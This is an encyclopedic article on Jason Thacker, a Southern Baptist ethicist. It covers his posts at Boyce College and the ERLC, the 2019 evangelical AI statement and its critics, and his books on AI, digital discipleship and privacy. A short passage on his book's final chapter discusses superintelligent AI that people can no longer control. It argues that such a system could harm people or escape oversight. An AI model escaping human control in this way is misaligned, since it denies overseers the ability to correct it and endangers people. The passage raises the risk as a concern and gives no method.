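# Jason Thacker: career and writings of a Southern Baptist ethicist of technology

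## Who is Jason Thacker, and where does Thacker work?

Jason Thacker is an American ethicist who writes mainly about technology and artificial intelligence (AI). He is an evangelical, meaning here a Protestant for whom the Bible is the final authority and personal conversion is the start of the Christian life. He teaches at Boyce College in Louisville, Kentucky, and directs the Research Institute of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the ethics and public-policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC). He led the drafting of two Christian statements on AI, in 2019 and 2026, and wrote *The Age of AI* (2020).

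Most of Thacker's career has been at Southern Baptist institutions. These institutions are loosely connected, which limits how much weight a statement from any one of them can carry.

### The convention, the commission and the college

The SBC is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with between 12.7 and 13 million members in just under 47,000 churches, according to Christian Daily's *Evan Lenow elected president of Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty*. It has no bishops. As the pastor Adam (2026) tells new members in *2026 SBC Annual Meeting Report*, the SBC "is not a top-down denomination": each church governs itself and cooperates by choice, mainly to pay for missions and theological education.

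Each year the churches send voting delegates, called messengers, to a two-day meeting. Texan's *Messengers gather to conduct the business of the convention at annual meeting* (2026) put attendance at the June 2026 meeting in Orlando at 11,690. Messengers approve a shared budget, pass nonbinding resolutions and elect the trustees of each SBC agency. The trustees choose and oversee the agency's president.

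The ERLC is one of the smallest of these agencies, with a budget of about $3.3 million in 2025. In a 2022 podcast interview, Beatrice Institute's *Episode 50 Transcript*, Thacker said that its Washington office deals with the federal government and the states, while its Nashville office does more of the research and produces material for churches. The agency grew out of a merger of older SBC commissions, and Thacker traces its roots to the early 1900s. McWhorter (2026), in *ERLC introduces new president during report to messengers in Orlando*, reported that it was pressing for legislation on abortion, religious freedom, technology and the protection of children, and backing a change that would let ministers who had left Social Security opt back in. A project of the agency had also just placed its hundredth ultrasound machine in a pregnancy centre.

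Thacker said that Southern Baptists have entrusted the ERLC to speak both to their churches and on their behalf. But nothing it publishes, including the 2019 statement on AI, can bind a self-governing congregation. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican and a Southern Baptist, described the difficulty in Christianity Today's *ERLC President Steps Down Amid Southern Baptist Discord* (2025), saying that the agency's president has "to speak for us without speaking for us." The ERLC has tried to stay close to what the convention has already agreed. The Baptist Paper's *Southern Baptists defeat motion to abolish the ERLC* (2025) reports that Brent Leatherwood, the agency's president at the time, told messengers that staff judged each possible policy by whether it was rooted in Scripture, reflected the Baptist Faith and Message (the SBC's statement of belief) and followed resolutions that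 messengers had adopted.

The SBC also has six seminaries, which train pastors and scholars. One is The Southern Baptist Theological Seminary in Louisville, usually called Southern Seminary. Boyce College is its undergraduate college. The two share a president, Albert Mohler, who appoints the college's teachers. Thacker therefore works for two SBC bodies, each with its own president and trustees.

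### The image of God and public theology

Christians draw the doctrine of the image of God, or *imago Dei*, from Genesis 1:26–27, which says that God made human beings in his own image. The doctrine holds that every human being has dignity for this reason. In the Beatrice Institute interview, Thacker stressed that a person's worth therefore does not depend on what they do or contribute, or on their strength or abilities. On this account, a newborn baby and a patient who will never wake have the same dignity as anyone else, which is why Baptists use the doctrine in arguments about abortion and euthanasia as readily as in arguments about machines.

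Thacker added that technology cannot change the fact that people bear God's image, but it can change how they see themselves and their neighbours. The danger he sees is that people will form a false picture of what human beings are. His argument depends on the premise that God made people in his image. He contrasted this with the materialist view that a human being is only a body, and held that the choice between the two views drives most of the social questions of the day.

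Public theology is the study of what theological and ethical beliefs mean for life outside the church. Much of the field concerns church and state. Thacker finds this focus too narrow because technology companies now operate across national borders and hold power of their own. He wants public theology to cover business, families and neighbourhoods as well. He suggested that "public theology commission" would describe the ERLC better than "public policy" does.

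### Education and posts

Thacker is from Tennessee and earned a Bachelor of Arts in communication studies at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. He then earned a Master of Divinity, a common degree for people entering ministry, from Southern Seminary. He has served at the ERLC since 2014, according to *Jason Thacker*, his Boyce College faculty biography.

Thacker's first job at the ERLC was creative director, and he says he came to ethics through reading while in that role. An early author page, HarperCollins Christian's *Jason Thacker*, lists him as both creative director and associate research fellow. He took a larger step in spring 2020, after *The Age of AI* appeared. Christianity Today's *ERLC Shifts Staff as Three Longtime Leaders Move On* (2020) reported that he became chair of research in technology as part of a staff reshuffle. Three senior staff had left within six months,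 including the director of research, Andrew Walker, who went to teach ethics at Southern Seminary. The agency divided Walker's duties among existing staff. By 2022 Thacker was also director of the Research Institute.

Thacker began teaching at Boyce as a part-time adjunct in autumn 2021. B&H Publishing Group's *Jason Thacker* lists his subjects at the time as worldview and apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. The seminary announced his full faculty appointment on March 17, 2023, and he became assistant professor of philosophy and ethics that June. In Southern Seminary's press release *Author and Ethicist Jason Thacker Joining Boyce Faculty* (2023), Mohler said he expected Thacker to become "one of the most significant ethical and theological thinkers" of his age group. Thacker was then a doctoral candidate and has since completed a PhD in ethics, public theology and philosophy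 at Southern Seminary.

Thacker teaches philosophy, ethics and worldview at Boyce. Worldview is the study of the basic beliefs about God, human nature and morality that lie behind a person's other opinions. He also coordinates the programme in philosophy, politics and economics and a certificate in worldview studies.

He also holds three outside positions. He is an associate fellow of the Kirby Laing Centre for Public Theology in Cambridge and a fellow in science and technology at the Land Center for Cultural Engagement, which belongs to Southwestern Seminary, another of the SBC's six seminaries. He also advises AI and Faith, a membership group concerned with religion and artificial intelligence, which he joined in August 2019.

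Biographies of Thacker contradict one another, mostly because some are out of date. AI and Faith's *Jason Thacker* still lists him as creative director, and ERLC's *Jason Thacker* still lists him as a PhD candidate. A bookseller's note, AbeBooks' *Jason Thacker*, adds a Master of Theology that Boyce does not list, so that degree is best left out. The Boyce biography is the safest source. It mentions the Brentwood Statement, the second of the two AI statements, so it dates from June 2026 or later. It lists both his Boyce and ERLC posts, and there is no sign of a change in the months since.

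Thacker is the ERLC's "senior fellow in bioethics", a title that may puzzle readers who know him for his work on AI. An older biography, Southern Seminary's *Jason Thacker*, lists him only as "senior fellow", so the label is fairly new. According to the ERLC profile, it covers abortion, reproductive technologies, medical care, euthanasia and end-of-life decisions. Neither the ERLC nor Boyce explains the change, but it probably reflects some division of labour. The 2023 announcement said that Thacker, then research director, would stay on as a research fellow after moving to Boyce, and an ERLC staff list from Leatherwood's presidency names RaShan Frost as director of research. Thacker kept his role at the Research Institute. He has also continued his work on AI, partly through other bodies such as Lifeway, the SBC's publisher, which issued the Brentwood Statement.

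### The ERLC's presidents and the votes on its future

The agency has been much less settled than Thacker's own career, with six leaders since he arrived, counting interim heads. Russell Moore, president from 2013, left both the job and the denomination in 2021. Daniel Patterson filled in, followed by Leatherwood, a former Republican Party staffer in Tennessee. Leatherwood served as acting president for a year before the trustees made him president in September 2022, as reported in Christianity Today's *ERLC Names New President* (2022). He resigned on July 31, 2025. Miles Mullin and then Gary Hollingsworth led the agency until a permanent successor arrived.

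The trustees unanimously elected that successor, Evan Lenow, on April 13, 2026, and he started on June 1. Barkley (2026), in *ERLC trustees name Evan Lenow next president*, describes him as an academic ethicist from Mississippi College who had been an ERLC research fellow since 2012 and had once directed the Land Center, where Thacker is a fellow. Lenow's background is closer to Thacker's than to Leatherwood's. Some pastors had asked for someone with that kind of background because they thought the agency could hire policy experts but needed a leader who knew the churches.

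The turnover followed years of argument over whether the ERLC should exist. Moore's opposition to Donald Trump angered many Southern Baptists, and the agency's positions on immigration, guns and abortion angered more. The press reports do not list technology among the main complaints. In 2022, messengers voted down a proposal to defund the agency. Christ Over All's *A Roadmap for Reforming the ERLC* recalls that Tom Ascol moved to abolish it two years later in Indianapolis. That motion also failed.

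At the 2025 meeting in Dallas, Willy Rice, a Florida pastor, moved to abolish the ERLC. Messengers rejected the motion by 3,744 votes to 2,819, or about 57 percent to 43, in the first exact count on the question. Rice presented the motion as a warning, saying "this is how we save it." He reasoned that because an SBC bylaw requires a majority at two annual meetings in a row to abolish the agency, a first vote for abolition would give it a year to reform. Richard Land, who had led the agency for 25 years before Moore, answered that it would be tragic to close the office just when Baptists had more influence in Washington than at any time in his life. Messengers also proposed narrower changes, including a motion to limit the agency's advocacy to policies in line with the statement of belief or with convention resolutions. *ERLC Survives, Constitutional Amendment Fails as Messengers Submit 28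 Motions* (Roach, 2025) lists that motion among those sent to the SBC's Executive Committee.

Relations between Thacker's two employers were awkward. Before the Dallas vote, Mohler, his president at Southern Seminary, had spoken of "grave doubts about the utility of the ERLC." Abolishing the agency would have ended Thacker's fellowship and the Research Institute, but he would have kept his job at Boyce.

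Lenow's election has calmed the dispute over the ERLC. Both Mohler and Rice welcomed it, and Reed (2026), in *Lenow elected ERLC President, Foshie concludes as chair*, judged a third vote on abolition much less likely. Reed also noted that the trustees had announced measures earlier in 2026 to keep the agency's work within the bounds of the Baptist Faith and Message and to make resources for churches a high priority. In June the messengers elected Rice president of the convention, which Smietana (2026), in *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president*, called a triumph for critics who think the denomination has lost its way. Even so, the messengers in Orlando did not vote on whether to abolish the ERLC. They offered 30 motions from the floor, and none of those described in Biblical Recorder's *Tired of task forces* (2026) would have closed the agency. The 2025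 decision to keep it therefore stands, and under the two-meeting rule the convention could not abolish it before 2028.

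## How did Thacker come to write about artificial intelligence?

Thacker grew up around computers because his father worked for a Fortune 500 technology company for most of his early childhood. His master's degree dealt with theology, missions and ethics. He recalled in *Interview with Jason Thacker, author of THE AGE OF AI* (Montoya, 2020) that he began reading seriously about technology while he was the ERLC's creative director, starting with popular books. One was *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts where technology will take humanity. He also read Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist at Google, and later opened *The Age of AI* with a passage from Kurzweil on how much of modern communication, manufacturing and security already depends on AI.

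Much of the secular writing Thacker found predicted a dystopia, and he thought it often reduced human beings to matter. Other people seemed to him either to fear killer robots or to dismiss AI as science fiction. In the Beatrice Institute interview, he said that "very few" distinctively Christian voices were addressing the subject. So he started writing, and by April 2019 he had published an ebook, *Technology & The Future*, according to *Artificial intelligence to draw evangelical focus* (Strode, 2019).

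Russell Moore, then the ERLC's president, encouraged Thacker to write about artificial intelligence. Moore was interested in the subject himself. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), he had asked his students more than a decade earlier, when he was a professor, to consider whether to baptise robots or cyborgs.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

Events at Google were the immediate prompt for Thacker's writing on artificial intelligence. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme begun in 2017, applies machine learning to military intelligence. Google supplied image-recognition software that searched drone video and flagged possible targets for human analysts. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work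 in April 2018, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google confirmed in June that it would not renew the contract.

Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles, pledging that Google would not build weapons, or any technology likely to cause overall harm unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google would still work with the military in areas such as veterans' health care and search and rescue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not explain how anyone would hold the company to these promises.

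Thacker wrote about the affair that November for Christianity Today. He thought the protesters were right to care about the people a drone might kill, and he called their concern an example of common grace, the theological term for good that God gives to believers and unbelievers alike. But he disagreed with their conclusion, arguing that more accurate targeting could spare innocent people and that the development of such tools "should be pursued if we have any hope of defending the oppressed."

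Thacker worried about who would be in control. Military strategists describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He wrote that as software takes over more of this loop, people will drop out because they are too slow. Pentagon policy kept a human in the loop for the time being, but he doubted the policy would last if other countries fielded faster weapons. He also feared that soldiers who never came near their enemies would start to see them as "blips on a screen".

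The ERLC based its case for a Christian statement more on Google's principles than on its drones. Companies and governments published many such lists of principles between 2017 and 2019. In an article setting out its reasons, the ERLC argued that Google's principles, and the later trouble over its ethics board, showed "a lack of moral clarity", and that neither companies nor governments are the final authority on human dignity. Google had scrapped that board a week after announcing it, and its parent company dropped the guideline against harmful applications in February 2025. The ERLC also complained that churches had come late to the debates on race, abortion and sexuality, and it wanted to speak early on AI.

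Thacker asked Moore whether the agency could produce an evangelical statement on AI, as it had on immigration and abortion. Moore agreed and put him in charge. In 2022 Thacker said this happened about a year and a half before the statement was published, which would mean autumn 2017. But Google's principles came out in June 2018, so if they prompted the proposal, the work took ten months at most.

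### Drafting and signatures

The ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" in Washington on April 11, 2019. Thacker developed the five-page statement with help from specialists in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019). He has said that pastors, ethicists, policy experts and politicians also took part.

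How much technical knowledge went into the text is disputed. Kara Smeltzer, then an undergraduate at Baylor University, examined the question in *A Christian Ethic for AI?* (2022), an honours thesis comparing Southern Baptist and Catholic documents on AI. Smeltzer attributes the text to the ERLC's Research Institute and counts 29 fellows who worked at Southern Baptist seminaries, 14 at Baptist universities and eight as pastors, together almost three-quarters of the total. Only one fellow worked explicitly in technology.

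That count may be inaccurate, because Smeltzer consulted the institute's list of fellows in March 2022, three years after the launch, and not everyone on it necessarily helped write the Statement. The list also leaves out outside readers such as Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon, reviewed the text before publication and signed it. Still, counting a few reviewers would not change the conclusion that the document was written mostly by theologians and pastors.

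The number of signatories varies with the date of the source, probably because some people signed late. Christianity Today reported about 65 at the launch, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reported nearly 70 at the end of April, and Smeltzer reported 73. Smeltzer found that 12 came from SBC-funded seminaries, 11 were pastors of SBC churches and seven worked for the ERLC. The SBC's president, J. D. Greear, and several of his predecessors signed. Signatories from outside the denomination included Jim Daly of the ministry Focus on the Family, the theologian Richard Mouw and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition.

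### What the twelve articles affirm and deny

The document has a preamble and twelve articles, each with an affirmation, a denial and a list of Bible passages. The first three articles cover the image of God, AI as a kind of technology, and how AI relates to human beings. The next eight cover specific topics: medicine, bias, sexuality, work, privacy and personal data, policing and other security uses, warfare, and government policy. The last is about what AI may become.

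In many of them, the affirmation describes a legitimate role for AI and the denial sets a limit. The signatories accept AI in policing and surveillance, for instance, in the article on security, but reject uses that "dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm our fellow human beings." In the article on medicine, they welcome AI as an expression of God's common grace but deny that anyone can finally abolish death and disease apart from Jesus Christ.

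In Article 2, the signatories "deny that the use of AI is morally neutral". Religion News Service shortened this to the claim that AI itself is not neutral. Thacker had written five months earlier that AI was "neither good nor bad", and he told the launch audience that Scripture never condemns a tool as evil. His statements are consistent with Article 2 only if the article is about the morality of what people do with AI, and the word "use" suggests that the drafters meant this.

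**The image of God.** In Article 1 the signatories affirm that God made each human being in his image, with "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral ...". They deny that people should use technology to overturn the authority over creation that God gave to humanity alone, or that they should assign technology human worth or moral agency. Smeltzer reads the whole document as a ranking drawn from Genesis, with God first, humanity second, and everything else, including machines, below them.

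Since the doctrine does not rest human worth on ability, no advance in a machine's abilities could raise it to the same rank.

Article 1 also lists moral agency alongside worth and dignity. If only human beings are moral agents, only they can be guilty. Article 3 accordingly states that God will judge only humanity, "on the basis of our actions and that of the tools we create."

In Article 10, on war, the signatories affirm that love of neighbour and the principles of just war should govern military AI. Just war theory is a Christian tradition, going back to Augustine, about when war is justified and what means are allowed. The signatories hold that "human agents bear full moral responsibility" for what a system does. They deny that anyone can delegate agency or culpability in war to AI, and that any nation or group has a right to use it for genocide, terrorism or torture.

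Suppose targeting software mistakes a wedding for an enemy convoy and a missile kills the guests. The officer who ordered the strike could not use the computer's choice of target as an excuse. But the officer, the programmers, the manufacturer and the government that bought the system may all have contributed to the deaths, and the article has no rule for dividing the blame among them.

Self-driving cars raise a similar problem. In *Evangelicals Take on Artificial Intelligence*, a Wall Street Journal article, S. Joshua Swamidass (2019) criticised the Statement. Swamidass, an evangelical scientist who uses machine learning to study why drugs become toxic, pointed out that a self-driving car may have to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian. Because Article 3 reserves moral decision-making to humans, he thought it might rule out cars that could save lives.

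Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that Swamidass had confused making a decision with being responsible for it. He argued that the people who program a self-driving car make its choices in advance and remain responsible for the results, even if they let the car learn from large amounts of data.

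Bartlett's reading is better. Article 3 explicitly approves of AI that informs moral decisions, but forbids people to hand over "moral accountability or responsibilities". The ERLC's own explainer on the Statement also treats self-driving cars as machines whose responses humans must decide beforehand. However, the explainer calls these cars "artificial moral agents", a status that Articles 1 and 3 deny to any technology, so readers other than Swamidass could also have found the position unclear.

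In Article 12, on the future of AI, the signatories affirm that AI will develop in ways no one can yet imagine, and that God alone has the power to create life. They deny that AI will make people more or less human, that it will ever reach "a coequal level of worth, dignity, or value to image-bearers," or that it will satisfy the human longing for a perfect world. They add that Christians need not fear it, because nothing that people make can defeat God's plan.

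Article 3 covers "any form of AI that will ever be created", so blame would stay with a system's makers even if it surpassed them at every task.

Swamidass objected that the line about God alone creating life seems to make artificial minds either impossible or immoral, when the signatories could have encouraged research into the question. The denial in Article 12 is narrower than he feared, because it concerns worth. A signatory could believe that a computer might one day have a mind and still deny that it would be a person's equal. But the drafters did not separate the question of minds from the question of worth, and their document on the future of AI would have been stronger if they had.

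### Reception and Thacker's reply

The launch drew more attention than Thacker expected. In *Nine months later*, his own assessment for ERLC, he counted over 80 mentions in major media. He said in 2022 that Politico and Slate had covered it. He was most surprised by the response from people who did not believe in God but liked the emphasis on human dignity, and he found wide agreement on data privacy in particular.

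Most of the evidence for this secular support is Thacker's own account. The clearest named example is Taylor Barkley of the libertarian Charles Koch Institute, who said he "couldn't agree more" that people should develop technology to promote human flourishing and relieve suffering. But he said this at the ERLC's launch event, and few people would dispute the claim he was endorsing.

Religious readers often welcomed the Statement but wanted more from it. David Brenner, a founding member of AI and Faith, called it "a pioneering move" that was strong on theology but weaker on the practical problems of new technology. Parker, who had signed it, still found it "anemic" on how sin affects the people who build AI, and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do. These comments appeared in Christianity Today, whose editor in chief had also signed the Statement.

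Critics also objected to how the statement dealt with jobs. The signatories call work part of God's plan and warn against using AI to move towards "lives of pure leisure". Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian pastor, thought they had missed the more urgent danger of mass unemployment. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he said that even an 11 percent fall in giving could close half of America's churches within a decade. That forecast was speculative, but he was right that a warning against leisure offers little to someone who has lost a job. Smeltzer cites a similar criticism from Elias Kruger, a data scientist and Christian blogger, who thought the article on work never directly addressed job losses. Kruger also found the security article contradictory, since police use of AI is bound to harm some people.

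Smeltzer considers the lack of scientists and technologists the most significant criticism. The treatment of informed consent best shows the effect of that lack. In Article 8 the signatories argue that consent is not enough to justify every use of personal data, and in passing they call it "requisite". Swamidass pointed out that medical researchers can ethically do without consent in many cases, and that a strict requirement would obstruct life-saving work such as his own. The drafters were probably thinking of technology companies that use consent forms as an excuse, but they wrote a rule without exceptions, which a medical data scientist would likely have caught. Bartlett's reply did not address the point.

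Thacker answered his critics mainly by explaining what the document was for. He said it was too short to deal with every issue, and its theology was deliberately narrow because the drafters were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals. When some readers questioned the articles on sexuality and the image of God, he replied that the drafters wanted a text that was "more timeless rather than tied to a specific cultural moment." He told the Beatrice Institute that the document should have "a really long shelf life", although some details would need updating.

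This is a fair defence of the Statement's generality, and Thacker showed how its principles could apply to a particular case. The day after the launch, he used the Statement in a Christianity Today article (2019) to condemn China's surveillance of Muslims, which he discussed again in a radio interview with NC Family. The defence is a weaker answer to Swamidass's criticism on consent, because that mistake concerned ordinary research practice, and accurate rules matter even more in a text meant to last.

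### Was it the first statement by a religious body?

Thacker has made this claim in several forms. In 2019 he called the launch the first time that "a Protestant Christian group" had set out guiding principles on AI for the church. On his podcast, Digital Public Square, he called the Statement the "first faith-based statement of ethical principles". In 2022 he described it as one of the only explicitly faith-based statements, "if still the only" one.

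The last version was wrong when he made it. His interviewer had just mentioned the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. The Rome Call does not disprove the claim to be first, since it came ten months after the ERLC's document. The Presbyterian Church (USA) was not ahead of the ERLC either. According to Benek, its assembly voted in summer 2018 against even studying AI.

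None of this rules out an earlier statement from another church or religion. The 2019 wording is easier to defend because it is limited to Protestants. DTS Voice's *The Age of AI*, a review of Thacker's book, makes an even safer claim by calling the Statement "one of the first" of its kind.

The ERLC issued the Statement as an agency, and Greear and the other SBC leaders signed as individuals, so it should not be called the first by a denomination. Messengers first voted on a text about AI at their 2023 annual meeting in New Orleans. Smeltzer uses "SBC" and "ERLC" interchangeably, so her thesis presents the agency's positions as the beliefs of the whole convention.

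## What do Thacker's books and dissertation argue?

Thacker wrote *The Age of AI* while he was drafting the 2019 Statement. John Dyer, who reviewed the book for DTS Voice, treats it as an expansion of the Statement's ideas, with more background and examples. Thacker's later books are less about AI and more about how phones and social media affect their users. His doctoral dissertation is about privacy.

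### The Age of AI

Zondervan published the book on March 3, 2020, for Christians who had given little thought to AI. In the first chapter, Thacker explains what technology and AI are and what the Bible teaches about human beings. Seven more chapters cover the self, medicine, the family, work, war, data and privacy, and the future. Most begin with an anecdote, describe how AI is changing that part of life, and end with theology.

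Thacker's main claim is that AI raises old questions in new circumstances. In the interview that Montoya published, Thacker named two: whether there is a God, and what it means to be human. The chapter on medicine, for example, raises the old question of whether a human being is more than a body. Software can find problems in a scan that experienced doctors have missed, but computers also tend to reduce a patient to data. A technology that restores a damaged limb may lead people to want to escape their bodies altogether.

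Thacker's answer is the doctrine of the image of God. Baptist Press quoted his line that "our dignity and worth aren't tied to our usefulness", an idea that matters especially for work. He expects AI to change nearly every job and many workers to need retraining, and he discusses universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Critics had complained that the Statement offered little to people who lose their jobs, and here he at least addresses the practical problem.

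Thacker's great fear is that people will come to see themselves as machines. He blames materialism, and he thinks people who describe humans as simple machines also tend to treat machines as if they were human. In the book, he recalls asking a smart speaker for an animal noise it could not find. It replied that it was "always learning", which struck him because only people used to learn on that scale.

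The last chapter covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level intelligence; superintelligence, which would go beyond it; and the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people lose control of them. Thacker writes that he does not fear that computers may surpass human intelligence. One reason is that a smarter machine would still not bear God's image, so it could never take humanity's place. Another is that Christians already know from the closing chapters of Revelation how history ends. In his final thoughts, he plays down the danger of an AI that takes over the world and says the greatest danger is people "using AI tools in ways that dishonor God and our fellow image-bearers".

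Neither reason shows that such a machine would be safe. A system does not need a person's worth to harm people or escape their control, and Christians who trust the ending of Revelation still have to ask what may happen before then. Thacker also separates misuse from takeover too sharply. If careless people built a system that nobody could control, that would be the kind of human failure he warns about.

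Reviewers liked the theology but wanted more ethical guidance. Dyer noted that Thacker often sets out an issue and then urges readers to "embrace wisdom", though he thought it would have been hard to give specific guidelines without a lot of detail. Raymond Stewart, an independent scholar, was more critical in his 2026 review. He quoted a passage on AI in medicine in which Thacker asks what moral guidelines people should give these systems, and complained that Thacker never sketches an answer.

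Stewart also disagreed with what the book says about war. Thacker supports developing AI weapons as a deterrent because other countries will develop them anyway. Stewart replied that nobody would accept this reasoning for biological weapons, so Thacker needed to say which deterrents are acceptable. This is a good objection, but it does not refute Thacker's earlier argument about Project Maven, that accurate targeting spares the innocent. That argument supports only weapons that are more accurate.

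The book has also dated. It came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, so its usual examples of AI are Siri and Alexa. Thacker expected realistic sex robots, but the scandal Stewart describes involved a chatbot that edited photographs of real people to undress them. Stewart thinks the book dwells on far-off possibilities such as the singularity. That complaint is weaker now that AI systems do part of the research on their successors. An edition from November 2024, listed by the bookseller Tertulia, has the same 192 pages and still calls Thacker the ERLC's creative director, so it is probably a reprint.

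### Following Jesus in a Digital Age

In *Following Jesus in a Digital Age* (2022), Thacker turned from AI to phones and social media. He wrote the book for believers with no special training. His thesis is that technology "disciples" people, using the church word for training someone in a way of life. To explain the idea, he told the Beatrice Institute that a Christian may spend a couple of hours at church on Sunday and some time each day in prayer, but the phone is there all day. He admitted that he grows uneasy when his own phone is out of reach, which he took as a sign that it had trained him to expect something new at every moment.

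The four chapters are about wisdom, truth, responsibility and identity. In an extract printed by the Biblical Recorder, Thacker contrasts wisdom with efficiency. He writes that wisdom takes time, while people look for new tips and apps to solve problems that technology caused. He chose "a digital age" for the title instead of "the digital age" because he thinks every generation has its own technological age.

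The book had mixed reviews. Life Is Story's review, *Following Jesus in A Digital Age*, called it "generic" and objected to the chapter on truth, the longest of the four. In it, Thacker says that progressives follow science on vaccines but ignore it on gender, and he criticises conservatives for accepting the Trump administration's false claims about the size of its inauguration crowd. The reviewer thought that the charge against progressives misrepresented the science, that the inauguration example was trivial, and that the comparison added to the polarisation Thacker deplores.

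AI and Faith's *A Review of Following Jesus in a Digital Age by Jason Thacker*, written by a scientist, recommended the book but found no peer-reviewed research in it, even where Thacker says that science supports him. This is a serious gap because the claim that phones change people is partly factual. Thacker's unease without his phone suggests an effect, but it cannot show how large the effect is or who feels it most. The reviewer's criticism that Thacker worries too much about deepfakes is less well supported. It relies mainly on a 2018 detector that was about 97 percent accurate, which is weak evidence that detectors can catch fakes made with newer tools.

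In 2023 Thacker published *Track: A Student's Guide to Social Media*, which covers part of the same subject for young readers. The bookseller Eden offers the two books as a pair.

### Is technology neutral?

Thacker seems to have changed his mind about whether technology is neutral. In the March 2020 interview, Fred Zaspel remarked that technology is neutral and people can use it for good or evil. Thacker told him he was "exactly right" and called technology "amoral". Some time after June 2023, Thacker appeared on a Center for Hebraic Thought podcast episode called "Technology Isn't a Neutral Tool".

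But in *The Age of AI*, which came out two weeks before he spoke to Zaspel, he had already written that technology is "not morally neutral" because it changes people each time they use it. A few paragraphs later he called it "amoral". Both statements are in *What Does the Bible Say about Technology?*, an extract published by Bible Gateway. So he held both positions in 2020, and his answer to Zaspel was loosely worded.

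The two positions are compatible. By calling technology amoral, Thacker means that a tool is not a moral agent, so only the person holding a sword can be guilty. When he denies that technology is neutral, he means that tools affect their users, even those with good intentions. His example in *Following Jesus* is the map on his phone, which lets him drive anywhere without knowing the names of the roads. A driver who relies on such a map for years may never learn the way.

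The main difference between Thacker's 2020 and 2022 books is emphasis. The first focuses mostly on how people choose to use their tools, while the second pays more attention to how those tools affect people's habits. In *Examining our relationship with technology with godly eyes*, an extract from the second book in the Southern Baptist Texan, he credits three writers in particular. The most important is Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian who wrote *The Technological Society* in the 1950s. Ellul's subject was "technique", the drive to find the most efficient method for everything, which he thought had come to dominate modern life.

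The second writer is the media critic Neil Postman, who held that once people let a technology into their lives, it does what its makers designed it to do. The third is Dyer, the reviewer of Thacker's first book, who warned that technology is most likely to enslave people when they stop examining it.

Ellul's influence on Thacker probably dates from late 2020 or 2021. The reading list for CPYU's *Episode 128 What Should We Know About Artificial Intelligence with Jason Thacker* includes Ellul's *The Technological Society*. The episode is undated, but the list also includes the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released in September 2020.

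Thacker agrees with Ellul only in part. He told the Beatrice Institute that instrumentalism and determinism are opposite mistakes. Instrumentalists think a tool has no influence of its own and only its use matters, while determinists think technology controls people so completely that they have no real choice. He finds some truth in both views and calls Ellul a "helpful corrective" for Christians who lean too far towards instrumentalism. But he thinks Ellul comes too close to determinism because, according to the Bible, people are responsible for what they do.

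Thacker may have changed his mind about whether every tool can be put to good use. In 2020 he wrote that even a tool designed for evil is not itself evil, and that God can redeem it for a righteous use. The notes for the later podcast list a segment called "Some tools don't have good uses". If that is now his view, he has given up some of his earlier optimism, though he can still hold that no tool is morally guilty. The view would also put more responsibility on the people who design and sell technology, since no customer could put such a tool to good use.

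### The edited books

Thacker also edited *The Digital Public Square: Christian Ethics in a Technological Society* (2023), whose subtitle echoes the title of Ellul's book. The main title is also the name of an ERLC research project he led. According to the Biblical Recorder, the project produced material for Southern Baptist churches, focusing on free speech and religious liberty.

Both fit his wider view of public theology. The year before, he had raised the issue of content moderation, companies' decisions about which posts to remove, with the Beatrice Institute. He observed that people of all political views think it matters but disagree about whether companies should remove more posts or fewer. He regards it as a question of discipleship as well as free speech, because what people read every day shapes their character.

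Thacker and the moral philosopher C. Ben Mitchell edit Essentials in Christian Ethics, a series of short introductions from the Baptist publisher B&H Academic. In November 2022 the ERLC announced eight volumes for 2023 to 2026 and named six that were under contract. Four of the six have come out: David VanDrunen on natural law, Jacob Shatzer on biblical ethics, David Horner and J. P. Moreland on metaethics, and Mitchell on bioethics.

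The editors have since added Gilbert Meilaender's *Christian Ethics* and James K. Dew and Jordan Steffaniak's *Moral Apologetics*. *Moral Apologetics* came out in April 2026 and ends with a chapter on transhumanism and AI. The series now has six of its eight planned books. AbeBooks lists the newest as the sixth of six and includes neither of the remaining announced titles, Bryan Baise on political philosophy and Paul D. Miller on just war. An author biography on the same site also credits Thacker as co-editor of *Baptist Social Ethics*, but there is no sign that this book has been published.

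### The dissertation on privacy

Shatzer, who wrote the series volume on biblical ethics, supervised Thacker's doctoral dissertation. In *Whatever Is Done in Secret*, Thacker (2025) argues that a right to privacy is part of being human because God made people in his image. In the first chapter he places privacy within the wider Christian discussion of human rights and explains how ethics depends on theology and philosophy.

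The second chapter critically surveys the language and models people use to discuss privacy. In an earlier essay for the ERLC, Thacker quoted the law professor Daniel Solove, who calls privacy "a concept in disarray" because the word covers so much, from freedom of thought and solitude at home to protection from police searches. Thacker blamed much of the confusion on the habit of basing privacy on personal autonomy, the individual's authority over his or her own life.

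He traced this habit in America to *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 case in which the Supreme Court found an implied right to privacy and let married couples use contraceptives. The case only partly fits his account, because Justice William Douglas based his opinion largely on the privacy of marriage, which is a relationship, and the Court did not extend the right to unmarried individuals until 1972.

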